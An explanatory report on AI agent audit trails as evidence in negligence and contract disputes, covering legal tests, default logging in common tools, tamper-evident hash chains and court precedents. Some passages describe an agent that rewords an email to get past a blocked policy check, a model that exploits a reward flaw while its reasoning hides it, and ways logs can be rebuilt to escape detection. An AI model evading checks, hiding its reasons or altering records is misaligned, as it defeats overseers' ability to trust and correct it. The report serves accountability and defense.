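# Audit trails for AI agents as evidence in professional liability and contract disputes

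## Agents, audit trails and disputes over professional work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as reading files, sending messages or placing orders, with little step-by-step direction. Lawyers, auditors and consultants use agents to search document collections, compare contracts, draft reports and file papers. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. Professionals who give work to an agent remain responsible for it, as they are for work they give to a junior colleague. If the work is wrong, the audit trail is often the only way to find out why.

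Professionals already use AI heavily, but they use agents less. In a Thomson Reuters survey of 1,816 people in law, tax, audit and related fields, 74% used AI tools several times a week (Legaltech Monitor, *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap*, 2026). In another of the company's 2026 surveys, only 15% of more than 1,500 organisations said they already used agents, and nearly a third had no plans to (Furman, *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*). That 15% has probably risen since. In England, an AI-based law firm approved by its regulator in 2025 has already won in court (Computer Weekly, *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, 2026).

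### Who decided what

When an accountant's spreadsheet gives a wrong total, the cause is usually quick to find. Someone typed a wrong number or wrote a wrong formula, and the formula is still there to read. With an agent, the instruction, plan, action and approval may each come from a different person or program, and the agent may act differently if given the same instruction again.

In a hypothetical case, a client wants to buy a company and asks its law firm which of the company's 300 supplier contracts let the supplier terminate if the company's owner changes. A partner passes the job to an associate, who types a two-line instruction. A planning agent splits the job among other agents. One searches the document store, one reads clauses, and one drafts the report. The firm's IT staff had decided months earlier which folders agents could open. The associate clicks to approve the plan. The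 partner reads a four-page summary and signs. The report omits a contract with such a clause, the supplier terminates it after the sale, and the client sues.

The finished report looks the same no matter how the contract came to be left out. The associate may have asked for "current" contracts when this one was up for renewal, or the IT staff may have closed off the folder that held it. The search tool may have returned only the first 200 results. The reading agent may have misread the clause, or the draft may have listed the contract correctly until the partner cut the row for length.

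*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives a small example from tests of agents. The task was to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. Code returned the right pair, Braintree and Honolulu, but a later agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. Anyone who saw only that answer might well blame the code.

Agents also make many small decisions that nobody asked them to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its agent for programming and related work. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Most sessions concerned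 software, and a model did the classifying, so the percentages may not apply to a law firm. People also don't necessarily approve each action. New users of Claude Code have every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Even a complete log does not always reveal which agent or step caused a failure. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested automatic diagnosis on the complete logs of 184 failed runs for which the right answer was known. At best, they identified the responsible agent 72% of the time and the exact step 53% of the time. On 300 further runs, from a collection in which researchers had planted the errors, they identified the exact step 80% of the time. Disputes will look more like the first set, since errors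 in client work are not planted. A human expert with a week and access to the people involved may well do better than these methods, but will rarely have such a complete log.

Many organisations cannot trace every agent action to a responsible person. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, only 28% could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their computing environments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes from this figure that, if it is representative, accountability is absent from roughly three-quarters of deployments. That conclusion is too strong, because an organisation that can trace its agents in nine environments out of ten still falls outside the 28%.

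### The questions an audit trail must answer

Delegated work is work that a professional hands to a person or tool while remaining responsible for it. An audit trail of such work needs to contain enough information to answer six questions.

- Who gave the agent authority, and within what limits? In the invented case the answer includes the partner's go-ahead, the IT staff's folder permissions and each handover from one agent to another. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, requires every log entry to carry this chain. A log that boils it down to "the agent decided" has lost the difference between a decision that someone delegated and one that the agent took on its own.
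- What was the agent told? The associate's two lines are only part of it. The provider (the company that supplies the AI system) and the deployer (the firm that uses it in its work) may both have written standing instructions, and agents instruct one another. An agent in the middle of a chain may drop or shorten the limits that a person set at the top.
- What did it see? The trail should identify the documents the agent opened and the results its searches returned. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds a further item that is easy to forget: which results an agent combined to produce the final output.
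- What did it do? This has to include failed attempts.
- Who reviewed the result, and at what point?
- What did that reviewer see? The partner saw a four-page summary, and a signature on the summary is weak evidence that anyone checked 300 contracts.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the record should include failed attempts and reviews. A company's agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses something it should not have. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, and that the agent then reworded it and got a person's approval. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get round the rules.

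An agent's trace, the technical log of one run, should contain much of what the agent was told, saw and did, including prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results. But Nian and colleagues find that existing tools often omit approvals, retries and handovers, or record them poorly. The trail therefore needs approval records, which show who approved which exact version of a plan, action or document, and what that person had in front of them at the time. Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it has. For example, if a firm requires a partner's approval before any report goes out, a log of tool calls alone is not enough to establish that the partner gave it.

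Several parties share responsibility for keeping these records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns agent developers the basic logging of inputs, tool calls and outcomes, along with the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts or answers. Deployers are to adapt the logging to their own use and protect the logs from alteration. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their trails coherent. In the invented case, that could be the law firm, its software supplier or a cloud company, and a contract should specify which.

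Asking an agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for an audit trail. Riper (2026), writing for fraud investigators in *Agentic AI as Evidence*, accepts that one can "interview" an agent, but only to find the underlying logs, prompts and approvals. The agent's answer is a new output, which may contain inventions or a tidy explanation that does not match what happened.

### What a claimant must prove

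The law attributes an AI agent's acts to people and firms. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on the subject, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind courts, and few AI cases have reached them. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee's wrongs.

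That leaves a smaller gap than it seems. A firm is still liable for its own carelessness and for an employee's misuse of an agent. Some duties are also non-delegable, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm the AI causes, even if the party used the AI carefully, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

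Clients who sue professionals mostly rely on negligence, breach of contract, or both. According to the California Legislature's analysis *AB 316*, a negligence claimant in California must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury resulting in damages. English law is much the same, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the loss must have been foreseeable.

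The agent's log usually matters less for proving duty than for proving the other elements of a claim. A law firm owes its client a duty of care whether or not it uses an agent, and the letter of engagement will normally prove it. Duty becomes contentious when the claimant sues the agent's provider. The developer of a narrow tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that users would struggle to spot. Records of who set the agent's limits and who knew of its faults then become important.

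Breach means falling short of reasonable care, which for a professional means what a reasonable body of the profession would have done. To decide this, the court needs to know what instructions the agent received, who reviewed its work and what the reviewer saw. In the English case of Cork v Smith, lawyers relied on a nonexistent insolvency rule generated by an AI tool, and the supervising solicitors did not know that anyone had used AI. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the judge's warning that lawyers must not leave their research and reasoning to an AI tool.

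The usual test for causation is whether the loss would have happened but for the breach. What the agent saw and did matters most here. If the client never handed over the folder containing the missing contract, a more careful review of the agent's work might have changed nothing. Deng and colleagues use a similar test in engineering, defining the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. But later errors can also be causes in law. If the reading agent misread a clause and the partner would have caught the mistake by opening the contract, the partner's failure to open it is also a cause.

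Gaps in the record can hurt the party that should have kept it. English courts may view a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, where the defendant's breach made the facts hard to prove. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports two examples from the legal statement: a developer that should have made sure its system recorded certain inputs, and a professional who should have written down a decision about whether an output was reliable. Experts can sometimes fill the gap by experiment, such as by rerunning the system with different inputs. This works far better if someone kept the original prompt, documents and model version. Even then, a rerun shows only how the agent tends to behave, which may differ from what it did at the time.

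Proof of loss comes largely from other evidence, such as what the supplier's departure cost the client. The audit trail can at least show when the report was sent, and therefore whether the client could have relied on it.

For breach of contract, a claimant must show a binding contract, a term that the other side failed to perform, and a resulting loss. Californian courts also require claimants to show that they performed their own side or had an excuse. The evidence needed therefore depends on what the contract promises. If it promises reasonable care, the evidence is much the same as in negligence. If it promises a definite result, such as a list of every contract with a change-of-ownership clause, a missing entry is a breach however careful everyone was. If it promises that a qualified lawyer will review each clause, the case may depend on the approval records alone. Authority matters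 most when an agent has placed an order or accepted terms, because the other side must show that the agent acted for the firm. The taskforce expects businesses to divide the risk of AI among themselves mainly by contract.

### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule, which Assembly Bill 316 added to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, applies to the law firm that used the AI as well as the software company that developed it.

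The final text of AB 316 bars the autonomy defence but expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. When the bill was before the state senate in June 2025, the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even on those three points. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still rebut them. The committee also knew of no defendant who had ever won with the autonomy defence. The senate nevertheless amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316* (2025).

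If the invented case arose in California, the firm could not argue in its defence that the agent skipped the contract on its own. It could still show that another company's search tool had silently dropped a third of the results, or that the client knew about the clause and would have bought the company anyway. The section doesn't require anyone to keep logs, but a firm will find it hard to shift part of the blame to its supplier without a record of what the supplier's tool returned.

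### One record through a dispute

The software can record the associate's click to approve the plan only when it happens. The firm then keeps the record for its retention period, which is set by law, a contract or the firm's own policy. Once the firm reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has a preservation duty to keep relevant records even if it would routinely delete them. Losing or destroying evidence that it should have preserved is spoliation. In discovery, which English lawyers call disclosure, each side must hand over its relevant records. Whoever relies on the entry must then authenticate it by showing the court that it is what they say it is, a record of this associate's click on this version of the plan at this time. Finally, the judge or jury weighs the entry. Even a genuine entry may prove little if it shows that the associate clicked at 6:42 p.m. but not whether the plan had been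 on the screen for ten minutes or two seconds.

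## What agent software records and how a log is protected from alteration

A firm that buys an agent usually relies on whatever the software records without special setup, so the default settings largely determine what evidence exists when a client complains.

### What common tools log by default

Microsoft's audit log covers its Copilot assistants and other AI applications that an organisation uses. For each interaction, Microsoft lists fields for the user, the time, the application, the agent's identifier and version, and the model's name and version. Other fields identify the files and emails that the AI opened, whether it read or changed them, and whether a policy blocked it. These fields would be very useful in a dispute about which documents an agent opened.

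The log records an identifier for each prompt and response but not the text, as Microsoft confirms for agents made with Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool. Microsoft can display the text in a separate security product. None of the common fields records a manager's approval or which agent handed a task to another.

Copilot records last 180 days by default. *Control 3.1*, a compliance guide that cites Microsoft, warns that this default applies even on the premium plan, which keeps email and document-storage records for a year. Customers can set a longer period. They must switch on pay-as-you-go billing before the log records anything from other companies' AI applications. Clients can easily take more than six months to discover bad professional work, so a firm that kept the default may lose its records before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit.

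OpenAI's compliance logs cover messages between users and ChatGPT, runs of custom agents and those agents' calls to connected applications, according to Elastic, whose software imports the logs. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they also cover prompts, responses and tool calls. OpenAI exports the logs as "immutable, time-windowed" files, but once a firm downloads a file, the firm's own storage has to protect it from alteration, and the firm decides how long to keep the copy. OpenAI offers the logs only to customers on its Enterprise and Edu plans, so a firm has no such record of client work that an accountant does on a personal account.

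Developers who build their own agents often use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its rules for AI are still in development. By default, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* call for recording the type of operation, the provider and, where available, the model requested and the model that answered. These can differ, as when a request for "gpt-4" goes to "gpt-4-0613", the version a rerun would need.

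Developers must opt in to record almost everything else a court would want to read, including instructions, prompts, outputs, search queries, retrieved documents, and the inputs and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry sensibly makes this content optional because it is often confidential and bulky. For live systems, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. A developer who opts in to recording retrieved documents need only log an identifier and a relevance score for each. If someone later edits a document, that record won't show what it contained when the agent retrieved it.

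For work that passes between agents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for each agent's name, identifier and version, which are recorded if the application supplies them. The conventions don't say how long traces must be kept, so retention depends on the system that stores them. They also allow developers to keep only a sample of traces. A sample of one run in ten may be enough for finding bugs, but it may leave out the run in dispute.

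### A tax return in eight log entries

In this invented example, an accounting firm's agent prepares and files a company's tax return. A sub-agent, which takes its instructions from the main agent, calculates the deduction for a new oven invoiced at $48,000. The full trail has eight entries and identifies each version of the return by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does.

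| Entry | Time | Full audit trail | What OpenTelemetry's defaults would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | An accountant tells the agent to prepare the return | A call to a model, without the instruction |
| 2 | 09:03 | The agent opens the client's accounts and the oven invoice | The name of the file-reading tool, but not of the files |
| 3 | 09:05 | The agent asks the sub-agent to work out the deduction | A call to the sub-agent |
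| 4 | 09:09 | The sub-agent returns $48,000 | The end of that call, without the figure |
| 5 | 09:12 | The agent saves version 1 (hash a41f), with taxable income of $312,000 | The name of the saving tool |
| 6 | 11:30 | The manager approves version 1 (hash a41f) | Nothing |
| 7 | 11:41 | The sub-agent rechecks the invoice and returns $84,000; the agent saves version 2 (hash 9c07), with taxable income of $276,000 | Another call to the sub-agent and another use of the saving tool |
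| 8 | 11:42 | The agent files version 2 (hash 9c07) with the tax authority | The name of the filing tool |

The sub-agent swapped two digits on its second reading, and the client underpaid its tax by $7,560 at the US federal rate of 21%. When the tax authority finds the error, the client blames the manager, who insists that the return she approved had the right figure.

Entries 6 and 8 show that she is right, because the hash of the return she approved differs from the hash of the return the agent filed. Entry 7 records what changed and where the new figure came from. This doesn't clear the firm, which let an agent alter a return after approval and file it. But the claim now concerns how the firm set up its software rather than whether the manager misread an invoice.

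OpenTelemetry's default settings would not reveal the late change. The trace would show that the agent saved something at 11:41, but it would contain no figures, hashes or approval to compare with the filing. Microsoft's audit log might be slightly more useful if the return were a file in Microsoft's storage, since it could show that the agent modified that file at 11:41. Someone who already knew that the manager had approved the return at 11:30 could then spot the problem. OpenAI's logs might contain both figures, but if the manager clicked "approve" in the firm's tax software, her approval would be recorded there instead.

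Storing the full trail is cheap. If the firm's agents complete 200 runs a day and each run leaves 2 MB of records, the total is 400 MB a day, or 100 GB over 250 working days, which fits on a memory card. Scanned documents would add to this, but if the firm already keeps a document elsewhere, the log can store just its hash. Client confidentiality is a much better reason than disk space to keep less.

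### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function, H, turns any text or file into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code.

A hash chain computes the code for each log entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

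h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). In the tax example, h(8) therefore depends on all eight entries.

Suppose someone at the firm later edits entry 3 to add an instruction that the sub-agent must not change its figure after the manager's approval. Anyone who recomputes h(3) from the edited entry will get a code that doesn't match the log. If the editor also replaces h(3), the mismatch moves to h(4), because the software computed the original h(4) from the old h(3). *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, includes a check that recomputes the whole chain and reports the first break.

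But an editor who holds the whole log can recompute all six codes from h(3) to h(8) in a tiny fraction of a second, and the rebuilt chain will be consistent. Digital signatures don't solve this if the firm also holds the signing key. A hash chain on its own protects the log only from people who can change just part of it. The firm usually controls all of it and may have the strongest motive to change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also points out that when a log stays under the operator's control, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

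The firm can guard against this by lodging h(8) with an outsider before any dispute begins. If the firm later rebuilt the chain, its h(8) would no longer match the outsider's copy. The outsider doesn't need to see the return, and nobody can work back from the code to the entries. The outsider could be a timestamping service, a public log or the client, for whom the firm could print h(8) in the letter that accompanies the finished return. *NovaFabric* (2026), another system for recording agent runs, traces these well-established methods to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. It also cites Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates that applies a related method across the internet.

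Lodging a hash protects only the entries that exist at that moment. If the firm lodges one every midnight, the manager has more than 12 hours after the filing to replace entry 6 with an approval of version 2 and rebuild the chain. The midnight hash would then match the altered log, and a later check against it would not detect the change. Lodging a hash as soon as the agent files makes more sense for work like this.

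In *aiAuthZ*, the hash chain covers hashes of sensitive content instead of the content itself, so a firm can delete client data by making it unreadable and still verify the chain. The log records the deletion as a separate entry. The firm can't then use the deleted text as evidence.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype built for disputes, including those between organisations that don't trust each other's logs. For each action, it records what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the versions of its software, and which agent delegated the task. The approval field includes the prompt the approver saw, which in the tax example would show whether the manager's screen displayed the deduction or only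 a button.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches, typically of 100. It reduces each batch to a 32-byte code that also depends on the previous batch's code. It publishes this code on a public blockchain, while the entries stay with the firm. Anyone with an entry and a short proof can check that the entry belonged to the batch.

Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with the full system and 20.3 with plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but the full system added about 27. Either figure is negligible compared with the seconds an agent spends on a typical task. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to close a batch and sign it. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

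Publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees. On the same assumptions, a firm with 200 runs a day, of eight log entries each, would pay about $9 a year on the cheaper network and about $27,500 on Ethereum.

An accounting firm probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the advantage of a blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. A firm and its client can agree on a timestamping service or an outside auditor in their engagement letter, which would be simpler.

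The prototype detected every kind of tampering that its designers tried. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 events, and also created forked logs, in which an operator shows different histories to different people. Plain logging detected none of the tampering. A hash chain alone detected every reordering but missed one in ten edits and one in ten deletions, those made to the last entry, because no later entry could expose the change. Adding batches made these changes detectable too, but only outside publication exposed the forks. The designers planted all the tampering in artificial logs, and the results match what the mathematics predicts, so the test mainly shows that the code works.

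In practice, the structured fields may matter as much as the hashes. In one test, a keyword search of the plain log for the check the software had run on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured log returned only the relevant one. This could save money for lawyers who pay people by the hour to review documents. Plain JSON logging is a weak baseline, though, and a mature commercial logging product might have narrowed the gap.

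The recorder can also encrypt each entry with a separate key. In discovery, the firm could then hand over the keys to three disputed entries out of 1,000 and keep the other 997 private. But if a court orders the firm to hand over the key for a whole batch, the other side can read every entry in that batch.

A firm has to keep the content of a log entry, as well as its hash, for as long as it may need the entry as proof. If it lodges the hash for entry 7 but its system deletes the entry after 180 days, the hash proves that a record existed but can't prove anything about the $84,000.

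### Approvals as log entries

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a language model's whole life, from the choice of training data to deployment and incidents. The log records both technical events and people's decisions. An approval entry states who is responsible, the reason, what the approval covers and any conditions. Other entries record waivers, which permit an exception to a normal control, and formal statements, such as that a dataset has the right licence.

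In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the audit log to find out which version of the model answered the customer, which settings were active and who had approved the release. Without the log, they would have to piece this together from emails, configuration files and several separate tools.

In the tax case, this log would help show who had decided that the model was good enough for tax work. It would not by itself catch the late change, because its approvals mostly concern models, datasets and releases instead of individual pieces of client work. But the proposal also lets an organisation require a matching approval before any release, and an accounting firm could apply the same rule to returns. Its software would then compare the hash in entry 6 with the hash of the return awaiting filing, and block the filing because the two differ.

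Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the design is practical, but they report no measurements of speed or storage. The library has a field for the name of the person responsible for an approval, but they describe no check that the name is genuine. A hash chain alone also does not support their claim that auditors can confirm that nobody has cut the log short. The Agent Flight Recorder tests showed that a chain still verifies after its last entry is removed.

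### Intact logs can be incomplete or false

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example of a log that passes every integrity check and still omits something. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it contains three emails with attachments. The firm's mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal software, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The hash chain can't show which explanation is correct, because it protects only the entries in the log.

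*Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents, and in all of them, only the software running the agent wrote the agent's record. People and AI models reading such records could name the fault in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Zhao and colleagues cite another result from the same research, in which a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

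The solution is a second record that the agent's software doesn't write. The tax authority's copy of the return is an excellent one, because it contains the $84,000 deduction whatever the firm's log contains. The firm should check that each filing the authority received has a log entry and that each logged filing reached the authority. Many other agent actions leave a second record like this, such as a bank's record of a payment or a court's record of a filing. Internal steps, such as the sub-agent's second look at the invoice, usually don't unless the firm routes them through separate software that makes its own log.

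Approvals need a second record too. In another part of the example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's chat window logs an employee's click confirming an email, but the separate server that issues permissions holds no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email violates the firm's policy. The click shows only that the window logged a confirmation under the employee's account. For the same reason, the manager's approval in the tax example is much stronger evidence if the tax software stores it, together with the hash a41f, outside the agent's control.

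Zhao and colleagues also show that a claim such as "a manager approves every return" is much easier to disprove than to prove. To disprove it, a client needs one filing without a matching approval and confidence that the approval log is complete. To prove it, a firm needs independent records that would have revealed any exception. If the approval log for one hour is missing, Zhao and colleagues would classify that hour's filings as undecidable rather than as violations. A court may treat the gap less leniently, particularly if the firm had a duty to preserve the log.

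A log can also be wrong even when it is complete and unaltered. Entry 7 proves that the sub-agent returned $84,000, but only the invoice, which reads $48,000, proves that this figure was mistaken. And an intruder who takes over the computer that runs the agent can write false entries from then on, with valid hashes.

### Agents that use a person's login

The tax authority's copy is good evidence of what the agent filed, but it may be misleading about who filed it. If the agent uses the manager's login, the authority's record will show that she filed the return at 11:42, even if she was at lunch at the time.

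*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that the person who asks for a task, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties to one action. The service often sees only the login. An agent may also let one person use another's permissions. If a trainee with no right to file returns can instruct an agent that is logged in as the manager, the trainee can effectively file. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

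Firms can largely avoid the confusion by giving each agent its own identity and recording whom it is acting for. Microsoft's audit log has separate fields for the user and the agent, which helps with actions inside Microsoft's applications. Those fields don't affect what an outside website records when an agent signs in with a person's password. In that case, the firm needs its own record of when the agent used the login, and a rule against people sharing an account with an agent. Otherwise, as with the fourth email in the example from Zhao and colleagues, nobody may be able to tell whether the person or the agent acted.

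### Reasoning traces as evidence of why

Lawyers will want to know why the sub-agent changed a correct figure, and its reasoning trace may offer an explanation if anyone kept it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave such text out of their recorder because the text's form varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Experiments also give reason to doubt that the text always reflects what produced the answer.

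In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In a further experiment, they trained a model on tasks whose scoring had a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

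Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued plausibly for "yes" both times. GPT-4o mini gave contradictory answers of this kind on 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on only 0.04%. This result is much more encouraging than that of the hint experiment, but the test is narrower, because a model can answer both questions consistently and still leave out what influenced it.

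Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may not apply to the agents of late 2026. The experiments still show that reasoning can look complete while omitting what changed the answer. In a dispute, any mention of an improper influence in the trace is a useful lead, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the agent.

Suppose the sub-agent's reasoning at 11:41 reads: "The client sent a corrected invoice for $84,000." The firm should look for the corrected invoice. If entry 7 shows that the sub-agent opened only the original, the explanation is false. An expert could also rerun the same model version on the same invoice a few hundred times and count how often it swaps the digits. That count may be as close as anyone can get to the reason for the mistake.

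## Machine records in earlier cases: hospital audit logs and the Post Office's Horizon system

Courts have had little chance to rule on the logs of AI agents, but they have decades of experience with other machine records. Audit logs in American hospitals have helped patients find out who did what. In Britain, the Post Office used data from its Horizon accounting system to convict hundreds of innocent people.

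### Hospital audit logs

A hospital's electronic record system logs who opened a patient's chart, when they opened it and what they changed. US hospitals keep these logs partly because of HIPAA, the federal law on health information. Its audit-control rule requires hospitals, insurers and others that hold electronic health information to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in their systems. The rule doesn't specify which events to log or how long to keep the entries. Federal certification criteria add that health record software must be unable to change or delete log entries and must be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log.

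Regulators intended the logs to protect privacy, for example by catching staff who look up a famous patient. Malpractice lawyers also use them to find out when staff wrote each entry in a patient's chart. Suppose a nurse's note says that she checked a patient at 2 a.m., but the log shows that she typed it at 9 a.m., after the patient had collapsed. The note may still be true, since nurses often catch up on paperwork at the end of a shift, but her lawyer will have to explain the delay.

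Hospitals don't usually include the audit log when a patient asks for a copy of the chart, so patients tend to get it through discovery. In Gilbert v. Highland Hospital, a New York trial court in 2016 ordered the hospital to hand over the log of an emergency department visit, which could help show what part the attending physician had played. In Vargas v. Lee, a New York appeal court in 2019 overturned a lower court's refusal to order a hospital to produce its log. The patient had asked only for the log of the period just after his surgery. The appeal court held that it was likely to bear directly on his care after the operation, and that his lawyers needed it to check that the chart was complete and unaltered. The hospital had not shown that producing it would be a burden.

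The patient in Vargas got the audit log without first having to prove that someone had tampered with the chart, which patients can rarely prove without the log. The narrow time window of his request also helped him. Similarly, a client who asks for the log of one agent run has a better argument than one who asks for a year of logs from all the firm's agents.

Both rulings decided only whether the patient could see the log. The prosecution of the nurse RaDonda Vaught shows more about what a hospital machine's record can prove, although it was a criminal case and the record came from a medicine cabinet. In 2017, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Vaught meant to fetch a sedative, Versed, from a computerised cabinet. She searched for "VE", used the override function and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient died. The cabinet's record left little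 doubt that Vaught had withdrawn vecuronium and used the override, but it couldn't show whether using the override was reckless. Her defence was that nurses at the hospital used it all the time. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and neglect, and the judge sentenced her to probation.

Researchers also use the logs to measure how clinicians spend their day, which gives some idea of how well log entries match real work. Arndt and colleagues (*Annals of Family Medicine*, 2017) combined the logs of 142 family doctors with direct observation and estimated that the doctors spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour day on the record system. But when Rule, Chiang and Hribar reviewed 85 studies based on these logs in 2020, they found that few had validated their measures against another source.

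Duration is particularly hard to measure. If a doctor opens a test result at 2:02 and next clicks at 2:09, she may have studied it for seven minutes or glanced at it and gone to see another patient. The "time in chart" that software reports depends on how long a user can go without a click or keystroke before being counted as inactive. A log of a partner's review of an agent's report would have the same weakness.

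### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, supplied the system. Independent operators called sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each should have. If a branch had less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally demanded that the operator pay the difference. It also prosecuted about 700 operators and their staff for offences such as theft and false accounting, acting as a private prosecutor with no police or public prosecutor to check its work.

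Many of the shortfalls did not exist. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, an operator recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. When the screen froze, she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so her branch seemed to be missing £24,000. Another bug made a discrepancy disappear from the branch's screen if the operator took certain steps while closing the accounts. The operator would believe that the books balanced, but the discrepancy remained in the Post Office's central records.

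Fujitsu's support staff could also change branch accounts remotely. In the first version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch, and the operator might not know. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. The problem resembles that of an agent working under a manager's login, but it is worse in one respect, because the manager at least knows that the agent exists.

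Fujitsu and the Post Office had records that could have exposed these faults. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and a fuller archive of each branch's transactions and keystrokes. The Post Office's contract limited how many requests it could make to this archive each year without paying extra, and it often prosecuted without checking the archive. Before the trial of Seema Misra, an operator in Surrey accused of stealing about £74,000, staff of both companies discussed the vanishing-discrepancy bug. In a note, they considered having Fujitsu write a figure into branch accounts by hand, and warned that this could raise questions about tampering. Misra's lawyers had asked for information about Horizon's faults, but nobody gave them the note. A jury convicted her in October 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

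Operators' own approvals then became evidence against them. At the end of each accounting period, an operator had to accept Horizon's figures before the branch could keep trading. The screen offered ways to make good a shortfall but no button to dispute it. Some operators signed off figures they knew to be wrong because they saw no alternative, and the Post Office charged them with false accounting. These facts closely fit a proposition put up for debate in *When the agent becomes a witness*, from the legal technology trade publication ComplexDiscovery, that an approval a person cannot refuse is not an approval. An approval record for an agent's work should therefore show what other options the screen gave the approver.

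### The presumption that computers work

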